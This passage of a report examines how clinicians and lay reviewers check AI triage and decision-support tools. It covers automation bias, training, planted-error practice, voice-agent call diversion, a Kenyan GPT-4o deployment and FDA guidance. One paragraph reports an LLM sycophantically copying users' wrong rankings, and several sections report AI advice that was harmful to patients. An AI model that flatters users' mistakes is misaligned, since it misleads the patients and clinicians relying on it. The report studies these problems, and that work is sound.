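These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones. The averages also include participants who did not read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

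In the trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did 14 points worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The trial can't show what the course achieved, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss; if they would have lost 14, it had no effect; and if they would have lost only seven, it made physicians trust ChatGPT too much. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more groups of untrained physicians, one given sound advice and one given advice with the errors.

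The study also had no group without AI. Some physicians who received error-free advice will have got a case right only because ChatGPT did. The 14-point difference therefore combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice, and only the harm from bad advice is automation bias.

An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap because all 60 of its physicians, also in Pakistan, had received AI training before the trial began.

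### AI literacy for students and lay people

A teaching exercise for second-year medical students had similar results. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who did badly at first gained most, which is partly to be expected because they had the most room to improve.

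Students whose answers got better or worse rated the AI as more influential than students whose answers didn't change. They knew that the chatbot had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved. Everyone had heard the lecture, so the 26 show only that one lecture doesn't prevent the problem. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a discussion with teachers after the case, which might help students see where they went wrong.

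*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared middle-school pupils who had attended a short AI literacy workshop with a control group as they used an LLM to solve science problems. The trained pupils accepted vague prompts less often and asked more follow-up questions. However, they were not clearly better overall at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones, so the workshop seems to have made them more suspicious without much improving their judgment.

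The difference matters for a triage tool. The table shows how two imaginary courses would affect Reviewer A from the earlier invented example, who starts with a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51.

| | Errors caught (of 130) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 870) | Wrong levels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 78 | 87 | 139 |
| **Course that only adds suspicion (c falls to 0.20)** | 93 | 145 | 182 |
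| **Course that improves judgement (d′ rises to 2.00)** | 89 | 57 | 98 |

Reviewers who take the course that only adds suspicion catch slightly more errors, but they also make 58 more mistaken overrides, about four for each extra error caught. A hospital that counted only caught errors would rate this course slightly better.

Training in how to use AI can also help lay people get better advice from it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to complete ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants did this before and after training in how to write prompts, which for some of them focused on sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. After training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but their mistakes still affected that advice.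 Such training might help someone describing symptoms to a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a nurse who sees only a finished recommendation and doesn't write a prompt.

Some hospital courses teach the rules for using AI, and the law may require this training. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses with previous governance training were more likely to follow the procedures for the warning system, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for how well nurses knew the rules, and it was not statistically significant in a weighted analysis. The survey measured whether nurses followed procedure, but a nurse can document every step properly and still agree with a wrong alert.

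### Teaching a tool's known failures

A more specific approach is to tell reviewers where a tool tends to go wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Mozannar and colleagues, used software to find groups of cases where people should or shouldn't rely on an AI, and taught these patterns to some participants. In an image task, participants who had AI help but weren't taught the patterns were right 77.2% of the time, and those who were taught them did 5.4% better. A simpler introduction brought no significant gain, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain the result. When participants answered exam questions with help from an LLM, teaching the patterns had no effect.

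Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure for the exam questions, because a person may know that the LLM is probably wrong and still have no better answer. They repeated the teaching with 20 people, mostly recruited from doctoral students and their friends, and asked them to predict whether they could rely on the LLM for each question. Eighteen of the 20 predicted better afterwards, and people without graduate-level computer science improved the most.

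The gains were uneven. The share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 40% for anatomy and from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the warnings to the wrong questions. A nurse who has learned that a tool misses heart attacks in people with diabetes could make the same mistake by upgrading every diabetic patient with an upset stomach. The study had no untaught group for comparison, and participants saw the same questions twice.

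Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth teaching. For a group of cases G:

coverage = wrong answers in G / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in G / correct answers in G

A warning with high coverage accounts for many of the tool's errors, and one with a high error ratio rarely leads the reviewer to check a correct answer. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but suggest that one in four might be enough in medicine.

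For example, Heerschap and colleagues analysed 10,030 emergency visits and found that their LLM tool undertriaged 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had put at level 1, an error ratio of about 2. These undertriaged patients made up about 60% of everyone the tool undertriaged. One sentence of training, "this tool tends to put patients who need immediate treatment at level 2", would therefore cover most of its undertriage. But reviewers can use that sentence only if they can recognise a patient in immediate danger, and reviewers with that skill may not need the training.

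A warning about a complaint is easier for a non-clinician to apply. For example, the statistical tool in the same comparison undertriaged most patients with sudden neurological problems. A call handler can recognise slurred speech without knowing its cause, and could pass every such call to a clinician.

Lessons about an AI tool's failure patterns go out of date. Using the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five failure patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 and one for the newer GPT-4o. A department whose supplier updates its triage tool may be teaching nurses about mistakes the tool no longer makes.

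### Practice on planted errors

Reviewers could also practise on AI recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and learn after each one whether they had judged it correctly. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations of this kind, along with making a first assessment before seeing the AI's. A search found no study that tested such practice on triage nurses, call handlers or lay raters.

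Experiments on other tasks suggest that the feedback is important. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people predicted whether an AI would answer questions about pictures correctly. Those who had immediate feedback on about 50 training examples were 13 percentage points more accurate afterwards than those who had none. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people picked which of two texts an AI had written, and were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad strategy and had no feedback to correct it.

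Without feedback, people may not learn from the errors they notice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), one group of participants used an assistant that made false claims, and another used a helpful assistant that made true ones. The first group was less easily persuaded, but by the end it trusted its assistant as much as the second group trusted theirs. The researchers think people may need an authoritative source to confirm their suspicions before they change their opinion of the assistant.

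Triage staff rarely find out whether their decisions were right. A nurse who moves a patient from level 4 to level 2 may finish the shift before the blood results come back, and an NHS 111 adviser seldom hears what happened to a caller. Trainers can solve this problem by planting errors in old cases, because they can reveal the answer immediately and no patient is at risk.

Reviewers' scores also depend on the size of the errors they are tested on. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those that were off by two. A practice set full of heart attacks rated level 5 would therefore make reviewers look better than they are,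 because many of a real tool's errors, such as rating level 1 patients as level 2, are much smaller.

Practice sets also need plenty of correct recommendations. In the Pakistani trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong. That proportion helps researchers measure an effect with few participants, but a nurse who practised with it might learn to distrust a tool that is right nine times out of ten. Giving nurses feedback when they wrongly override the tool, as well as when they miss its errors, should make this less likely.

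### Changing what the reviewer sees

A hospital can change the software instead of training reviewers, for example by hiding recommendations that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions significantly worse than those they made alone. Withholding the inaccurate predictions restored overall accuracy, but clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI.

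One possible reason for the increase in missed treatment is that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase appeared among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The equivalent error in triage is undertriage, and it would affect the patients for whom the tool's predictions are most uncertain. A short lesson explaining that a blank means low confidence might prevent it, but the experiment didn't test one. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a real tool can withhold only its low-confidence recommendations, so some wrong ones would stay on the screen.

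## Clinicians placed in the triage process

Even a well-trained reviewer can catch only the errors that reach them, so a hospital also has to decide where in the process its clinicians should work. A triage nurse can decide every case with the AI's recommendation on screen. A separate clinical team can screen the AI's alerts and contact the staff looking after the patient. Or the AI can speak to patients first and refer only some to a nurse.

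| | What clinicians see | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage nurse decides** | Every patient, with the AI's level | Levels that are too urgent or not urgent enough | Those that a short assessment doesn't reveal |
| **Separate team screens alerts** | Records of patients the AI flags | False alarms | Sick patients the AI doesn't flag |
| **AI handles intake** | Calls the AI passes on | Calls passed on with the wrong urgency | Urgent calls the AI treats as routine |

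### The triage nurse decides

Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied nurses working with an AI triage tool at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. The tool is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic study of the same departments, describe how it works. From the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, it estimates three probabilities:

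- **Critical care:** the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital.
- **Emergency surgery:** the patient will have an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department.
- **Admission:** the patient will need a hospital bed.

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of what influenced it. The nurse records whether they agree and then assigns a level, which can differ from the recommendation.

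Nurses who know which outcomes a triage model predicts can watch for specific errors. For example, a model trained to predict hospital admission could rate a patient with a severe allergic reaction as low risk, because such a patient can go home the same day. A nurse who sees swollen lips and hears wheezing would recognize that the patient needs urgent treatment.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each department started using the tool with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

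| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Levels 1 and 2** | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| **Level 3** | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| **Levels 4 and 5** | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| **Median stay in the department** | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put almost the same number of patients at levels 1 and 2 as before (22,721 compared with 22,769), although visits had risen by about 9%. They also identified more of the patients who went on to need critical care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study. If the mix of patients stayed the same, the nurses weren't simply being more cautious, because more cautious nurses would have put a larger share of patients at levels 1 and 2.

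The extra patients at levels 4 and 5 could go to a fast-track area instead of waiting for a bed. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Patients at the most urgent levels reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

Chest pain became more common among patients at the least urgent levels. Those levels may be right, since a pulled muscle can also cause chest pain, but the nurse will more often see a low level recommended for somebody like the 61-year-old man with a tight chest. The study did not establish whether the new triage levels improved patients' health after they left the emergency department.

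### What the nurses contributed

The before-and-after study can't isolate the nurses' contribution because the tool never decided alone. Nurses worked without it in the first period and with it in the second. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single event is less likely to explain the results, but seasonal changes or the later stages of the pandemic could account for part of them.

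Nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than it would have done alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform the same as the tool, so any difference must come from overrides. The overrides by nurses who often agreed seem to have been mostly good.

Telling nurses to agree with the tool more often would not necessarily improve triage. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may already have had better clinical judgement, which helped them recognise when the tool was right. A nurse with poor judgement who agreed more often would get closer to the tool's accuracy but would not learn which recommendations to reject.

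A hospital could measure the nurses' contribution by recording the tool's triage level for every patient but showing it to nurses for only a randomly chosen half. It could assess nurses and the tool separately on the patients whose level was hidden, and nurses using the tool on the rest. If nurses using the tool did no better than the tool alone, their overrides would not be improving triage on average, though they might still catch a few dangerous errors.

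### A separate team screens the alerts

On hospital wards, help for a patient who is getting worse usually depends on a bedside nurse noticing and raising the alarm. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (2024) sets out the case for also alerting senior clinicians or a rapid response team elsewhere, who may catch a problem the bedside nurse misses.

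Software calculates a risk score from a patient's record. When the score passes a threshold, a clinician on a separate team opens the record and judges whether the alert is plausible. If it is, the clinician phones the ward, where staff examine the patient and decide what to do.

The best-known early example is the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Specially trained nurses reviewed its alerts remotely and contacted rapid response nurses at the patient's hospital. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared two groups at 19 hospitals: patients who reached the alert threshold after the system went live, and earlier patients who would have reached it. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).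 The hospitals introduced the software, the remote nurses and a standard response at the same time, so this study can't isolate the nurses' contribution either.

Duke University Hospital used a similar arrangement with Sepsis Watch for emergency patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Rapid response nurses watched a dashboard and phoned the treating doctor about patients who worried them. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins describe the effort nurses put into deciding when and how to call a busy doctor about a patient the nurses had not seen. A hospital would miss this work if it counted only the time nurses spent reading alerts.

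Even simple alerts can prompt more treatment. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system at a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, or from 8.1% to 6.5% of patients. This was another before-and-after comparison, and it can't separate the effect of the team's judgement from that of the extra monitoring.

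A later study shows that the response to an alert can easily distort the results. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients whom an AI had flagged as high risk. Staff were free to ignore the alerts. Among the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Their adjusted risk was 46% lower, with a wide confidence interval of 12% to 80% lower.

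Those percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 cardiac arrests. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would count in the group without a response. A few such patients could explain much of the difference. Staff may also have chosen not to reassess dying patients whom further treatment would not have helped. Randomly assigning which alerts received a response would avoid both problems, though doctors might reasonably refuse to leave a worrying alert unanswered.

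An emergency department could use a separate team for its waiting room, with a nurse in another room checking patients whose triage levels look too low. That nurse would have fewer interruptions than the nurse at the desk, but couldn't see a patient turn grey. The nurse would also have no reason to open the record of a patient the AI had wrongly rated as low risk.

### The AI takes the call first

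In December 2026, Hughes reported Duke Cancer Institute's rollout of Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health that determines which calls go straight to a triage nurse. Sage collects information from callers and filters out requests that don't need a clinician. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). Sage is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

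If most of the diverted calls concern appointments, nurses have more time for patients with serious side effects. But these figures measure calls and hours, not whether the agent sent the right patients to the nurses. Yesil warns that fewer calls don't mean safer decisions, and that a low fever after chemotherapy can signal a life-threatening infection.

Suppose a woman who had chemotherapy nine days ago calls to move a blood test because she has been shivery and doesn't feel up to the drive. A nurse would ask for her temperature straight away, because chemotherapy can leave a patient with too few white blood cells to fight an infection. The agent may ask too, if its developers have prepared it for symptoms mentioned in calls about appointments. If it moves the appointment and ends the call, no nurse will know that she was shivering.

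Even when the agent passes the call on to a nurse, its summary may leave out the patient's pause before "I'm fine" or her husband saying in the background that she hasn't eaten since yesterday. The nurse can ring back and ask more questions, but only if something in the summary raises a doubt.

Nurses also can't estimate the agent's error rate from the calls they receive. Out of every 1,000 calls, 490 that would once have gone straight to a nurse no longer do. If the agent missed an urgent symptom in 1% of those, about five patients would be affected, and none would appear in the nurses' queue. The nurses might conclude that the agent was working perfectly, because it had correctly passed on every call they saw.

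A random sample of diverted calls would give them a better idea of how often patients are missed. At an error rate of 1%, a nurse would have to listen to about 300 calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed patient. At five minutes a call, that would take 25 hours. Four such reviews a year would take 100 hours, or about 1.4% of the projected saving. Even if the nurse found no errors in 300 calls, the rate could still be nearly 1%, so a cancer centre that considered this too high would need a larger sample. Clinicians on NHS 111 similarly reassess only the calls that advisers pass on, so they don't see errors in the rest.

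In Duke's endocrinology division, nurses read all patient messages first, answer those they can and forward the rest. This means they can notice a worrying symptom in an administrative message. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that the arrangement protects doctors from unnecessary messages but has moved a substantial amount of work onto the nurses.

*Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes one of the companies that promise to combine AI-supported triage with nurses trained in cancer care. The nurses' expertise would help the shivering patient only if her call reached one of them.

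### Rejecting an error and correcting it

A nurse at the emergency department desk who disagrees with the tool can overrule it by entering a different triage level. If a voice agent or an LLM continues to work on the case, overruling one decision may not be enough, because the same error can affect the next decision.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how AI systems respond to different kinds of feedback. They used 300 cases from a heart department in China, an American hospital database and a set of teaching cases. The systems received each case in stages and had to choose tests, treatments and next steps using only the information available at that point. The researchers found the first serious error in a case, kept everything before it the same, and let the system continue with different feedback. A bare rejection only asked the system to reconsider,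 while a correction also stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

Clinical raters, who did not know which feedback the system had received, judged what happened in 150 cases.

| | Bare rejection | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Original error resolved at the next stage** | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| **Error resolved and next decision acceptable** | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| **New potentially unsafe element within two stages** | 19.7% | 30.2% |

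Ordinary prose resolved about as many errors as a structured format (72.6%), so the improvement seems to have come from the clinical content. A lay reviewer can ask an AI to reconsider, but usually can't explain that shivering nine days after chemotherapy may mean a dangerous infection and that the patient needs to be seen tonight.

This experiment tested the AI's response to feedback, not the skill of human reviewers, because someone had already found the error and worked out the right answer, as a real reviewer would have to do. If a nurse caught 60% of errors and always wrote a good correction, the AI would resolve about 44% of all errors at the next stage (0.60 × 0.736). If a reviewer caught just as many but could only reject them, the AI would resolve about 15%. The second figure is probably too high for lay reviewers, who would likely also catch fewer errors.

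The new unsafe elements are harder to interpret. Few of the corrections were themselves risky. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems sometimes kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. For example, a correction might rightly lead an AI to treat a patient's chest pain as a possible heart attack. If later tests pointed to a blood clot in the lung, an AI that kept following the correction could choose the wrong treatment.

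This can explain only part of the increase. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, such claims would account for about four points of the 10.5-percentage-point difference between the two kinds of feedback. That difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 points.

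The comparison also makes bare rejection look safer than it was, because an original error that persisted didn't count as new, and the system was still making that error in three-quarters of cases after a bare rejection. After a correction, 39.6% of cases ended with the error resolved, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages. After a bare rejection, at most 15% did. A correction with reasons is therefore much better than a bare rejection, but a clinician should look at the case again when new results arrive.

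These numbers are an uncertain guide to triage. The cases involved diagnosis and treatment, mostly over a hospital stay. The researchers ran only smaller, openly available models on two-thirds of the 150 cases, and the leading models may handle corrections differently. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harm. When ten raters judged the same 50 errors in a separate pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.16).

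### Harmful advice that reached the record

Harmful AI advice can reach a patient's record even when a clinician makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record, as reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most staff there are clinical officers, who are not physicians but may diagnose and prescribe independently. Clinicians wrote their notes, clicked a button to get advice from GPT-4o, and then decided whether to change anything.

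A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. The clinical officers appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

Recognising some errors required clinical or local knowledge. For a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right belly, GPT-4o did not suggest a pregnancy test, an omission also found in the invented triage conversation about stomach pain. In another case, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

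The officers followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but acted on a much smaller share of the helpful ones. In 547 cases, the physicians found safety concerns in the officers' original notes. GPT-4o's advice led the officers to reduce the risk in only 118 of these cases, and in another 362 they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

Taken literally, these numbers mean that the officers rejected helpful advice more often than harmful advice, which would give them a negative d′. They were probably not that bad at telling the two apart. Agweyu and colleagues later checked the cases flagged as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. In such a case, an officer who changed nothing would appear to have adopted harmful advice. Helpful advice usually required a change, and the officers left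 their notes as they were in 62% of all consultations. Reluctance to change the notes could therefore explain much of both results.

The 67 cases show that harmful advice entered the record even with a clinician present, but they do not show that GPT-4o caused all 67 errors. The physicians' ratings are also uncertain, since one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), the same research group tested a later version that gave advice automatically. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the AI, but not statistically significantly so (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to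 1.08). The AI did improve the officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded.

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but judged the officer's decision on whether to follow it to be unjustified in 72%. Officers disregarded the advice completely in only 232 cases, so the physicians must also have faulted at least 484 decisions that followed it fully or partly.

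### Staff time, alerts and loss of skill

Clinical review doesn't always add much time. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient. The clinical officers were already seeing every patient, so the trial doesn't show what it would cost to hire someone to check a tool that otherwise works alone.

The three American departments treated 9.6% more patients in the second period without adding staff or space. The median stay was shorter, but multiplying it by the number of visits suggests that patients spent roughly 3% more time there in total. A faster process may therefore not make nurses less busy, and if a department uses all the time it saves to see more patients, none of that time is left for checking the AI.

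How much a hospital can afford to pay for such a tool depends on how its costs are counted. Levin and colleagues estimate that if each patient's stay becomes 5% shorter and new patients fill the space, a hospital breaks even at $66.02 per visit when most of its costs are fixed, but at only $4.69 if every extra visit costs as much as an average one. The researchers measured revenue but estimated costs, and four of the eight also work for companies in the group that makes the tool. A hospital should therefore repeat the calculation with its own figures and include any extra staff it needs for review.

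A separate team costs more because it needs staff who are free to answer alerts. In the cardiac arrest study, the AI flagged about eight patients a day. About 46 of the 2,906 flagged patients, or one in 63, had a cardiac arrest. Some of the others may have avoided one because staff responded, but a nurse reviewing the alerts will still find that most are not followed by a cardiac arrest.

Sensitive alerts produce many false alarms when few patients deteriorate. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* (2025) studied 905 ward patients, of whom 38 deteriorated. Single alerts caught most of these patients but also flagged many others. If a system caught 95% of the 38 and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, staff would get 36 useful alerts and 173 false ones. The patients who deteriorated also had more alerts each, so a team could reduce false alarms by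 waiting for a second alert before calling the ward, but sick patients would then wait longer for help.

How each arrangement affects nurses' skills is uncertain. Nurses at the desk could lose skill, as the doctors in the colonoscopy study may have. Nurses on a line like Duke's might get more practice with serious symptoms because fewer routine calls reach them. But a new nurse who hears only calls selected by an AI may never learn to recognise a worrying remark in an ordinary conversation about an appointment.

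Hiding the tool's recommendation for some patients would give triage nurses regular practice at deciding alone, and the hospital could use the results to check whether their unaided accuracy was falling. But those patients would lose any benefit of the tool, so a hospital that believes the tool helps nurses find critically ill patients could do this in only a small number of cases.

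## Clinical roles in approving and monitoring a tool

A triage nurse can overrule a tool's recommendation for one patient, but usually has little say in whether the hospital uses the tool. A hospital committee may approve it, a procurement team negotiates the contract, and a regulator may have to clear the product before the company can sell it. If the hospital wants to study the tool, a research ethics board reviews the plan. Many people in these groups are managers, lawyers or statisticians, and a doctor on the hospital committee may never have done triage.

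### A vendor file, line by line

Suppose a company wants to sell a triage tool to an emergency department that uses the ESI. The tool takes a patient's age, sex, main complaint, past conditions and one set of vital signs, and recommends an ESI level. The company makes eight claims in its file.

| Claim in the file | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| **"Catches 96% of critically ill patients"** | Statistician |
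| **"Tested on 12,400 adult visits at two hospitals"** | Statistician for the numbers, triage nurse for the case mix |
| **"Critically ill" means intensive care or death in hospital** | Triage-trained clinician |
| **"Covers the 40 most common complaints"** | Triage-trained clinician |
| **"Works equally well for all patients"** | Statistician and patient representative |
| **"Nurses accepted 94% of recommendations"** | Statistician for the figure, local triage nurse for what staff do next |
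| **"The nurse stays in control"** | Lawyer for the contract, triage nurse for the practice |
| **"Not a medical device"** | Lawyer, with help from a triage nurse |

The statistician can test the 96% without knowing any medicine. An appendix shows that the tool caught 240 of 250 critically ill patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 98%. The statistician should also ask whether the company built the tool on the same visits, because that would make it look better than it is. Small numbers can make such a claim almost worthless. One of the primary care studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed found a sensitivity of 100% for emergencies, but it included only ten, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 69%.

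The company also left out 2,100 visits because the records had no vital signs. If 90 of those patients were critically ill and the tool would have caught 60 of them, its sensitivity falls to 300 out of 340, or 88%. The statistician can do this calculation but has to guess the 90 and the 60. A triage nurse can explain why vital signs go missing. Some patients arrive so ill that staff rush them to a resuscitation bay before recording anything, and nobody would consult a tool about them. Others are confused and won't keep a blood pressure cuff on. Staff can easily mistake them for drunk, so the tool's performance on these patients matters a lot. The nurse can also compare the two test hospitals with this one. If this hospital is next to a dialysis centre, the nurse will want to know how many dialysis patients the test included.

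It takes clinical knowledge to see which patients the company's definition of "critically ill" leaves out. A 19-year-old man with a twisted testicle needs an operation within about six hours to save it. He usually goes home soon afterwards without intensive care, so the company's test counts him as not critically ill and would not penalise a tool that put him at level 4.

The 40 complaints account for 93% of visits, but a triage nurse would look at the other 7% and find overdoses there. Someone who has taken too much paracetamol (acetaminophen) can feel well and have normal vital signs for hours, but the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose. If the tool relies on vital signs, it could leave this patient in the waiting room for three of those hours. A statistician could confirm that the company never tested the tool on overdoses, but only after thinking to check for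 them.

To check the claim about all patients, the statistician can request results for separate groups. Alamoudi and colleagues found that none of their four studies had checked whether accuracy differed between groups, although some had collected the data to do so. A patient representative may think of people whom the company didn't count at all, such as those who need an interpreter to describe their pain.

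The 94% acceptance rate shows only that nurses usually agreed with the tool. If they had stopped checking it, the rate would be even higher. The committee also needs to know what happens after a nurse accepts a level. Suppose that in this hospital, level 3 patients wait opposite the triage desk, while level 4 patients go to a minor injuries unit down the corridor with one nurse and no heart monitor. Assigning a level 3 patient to level 4 is then much more dangerous than the one-level difference suggests. Even an emergency physician wouldn't know this if they came from another hospital.

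A lawyer can check the contract to see who is liable if a nurse follows a wrong recommendation. A triage nurse will want to know whether overriding the tool takes one click or a typed explanation while 12 people are waiting. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a similar distinction in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. A nurse informaticist can explain how an alert moves through the electronic record, and a triage nurse what happens when it arrives halfway through assessing a patient.

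### The United States

The lawyer can check the last claim, "not a medical device", against a US law of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the current text, dated 29 January. Decision support software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions:

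- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

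The invented tool might meet the first condition, because the FDA doesn't generally count one routine set of vital signs as a signal pattern, but it would almost certainly fail the fourth. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It therefore counts an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, as well as an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. It is less strict about software that directs patients with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to other treatment, but not about software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

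So the company's claim is probably wrong. The hospital could still buy the tool, but the FDA would regulate it and might have to review it before sale. The guidance isn't legally binding.

The FDA justifies the time limit by saying that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. This is plausible, though the three experiments on time pressure discussed earlier didn't involve experts. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has moved the time-critical test from the third condition to the fourth without defining "time-critical". Chest pain in an emergency department surely qualifies, but an online form that handles both chest pain and itchy moles is harder to classify.

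The exemption doesn't cover tools that give their recommendations to patients. It also seems not to cover tools for call handlers without a clinical licence, since the FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. The exemption therefore depends on having a clinician as reviewer. However, the fourth condition concerns what the manufacturer intends and discloses, so the software's legal status doesn't change if a nurse never looks at the basis of a recommendation.

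The FDA's list of recommended disclosures is useful to a hospital even when the tool is a device. It includes the intended patients, the required inputs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and a warning when a patient's data are missing. One of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, fails the fourth condition partly because the developer doesn't disclose whether the development and test data were independent, or how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups. A committee could ask the same questions about the 12,400 visits in the invented file.

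The guidance doesn't tell an American hospital whom to put on its committee.

### The European Union

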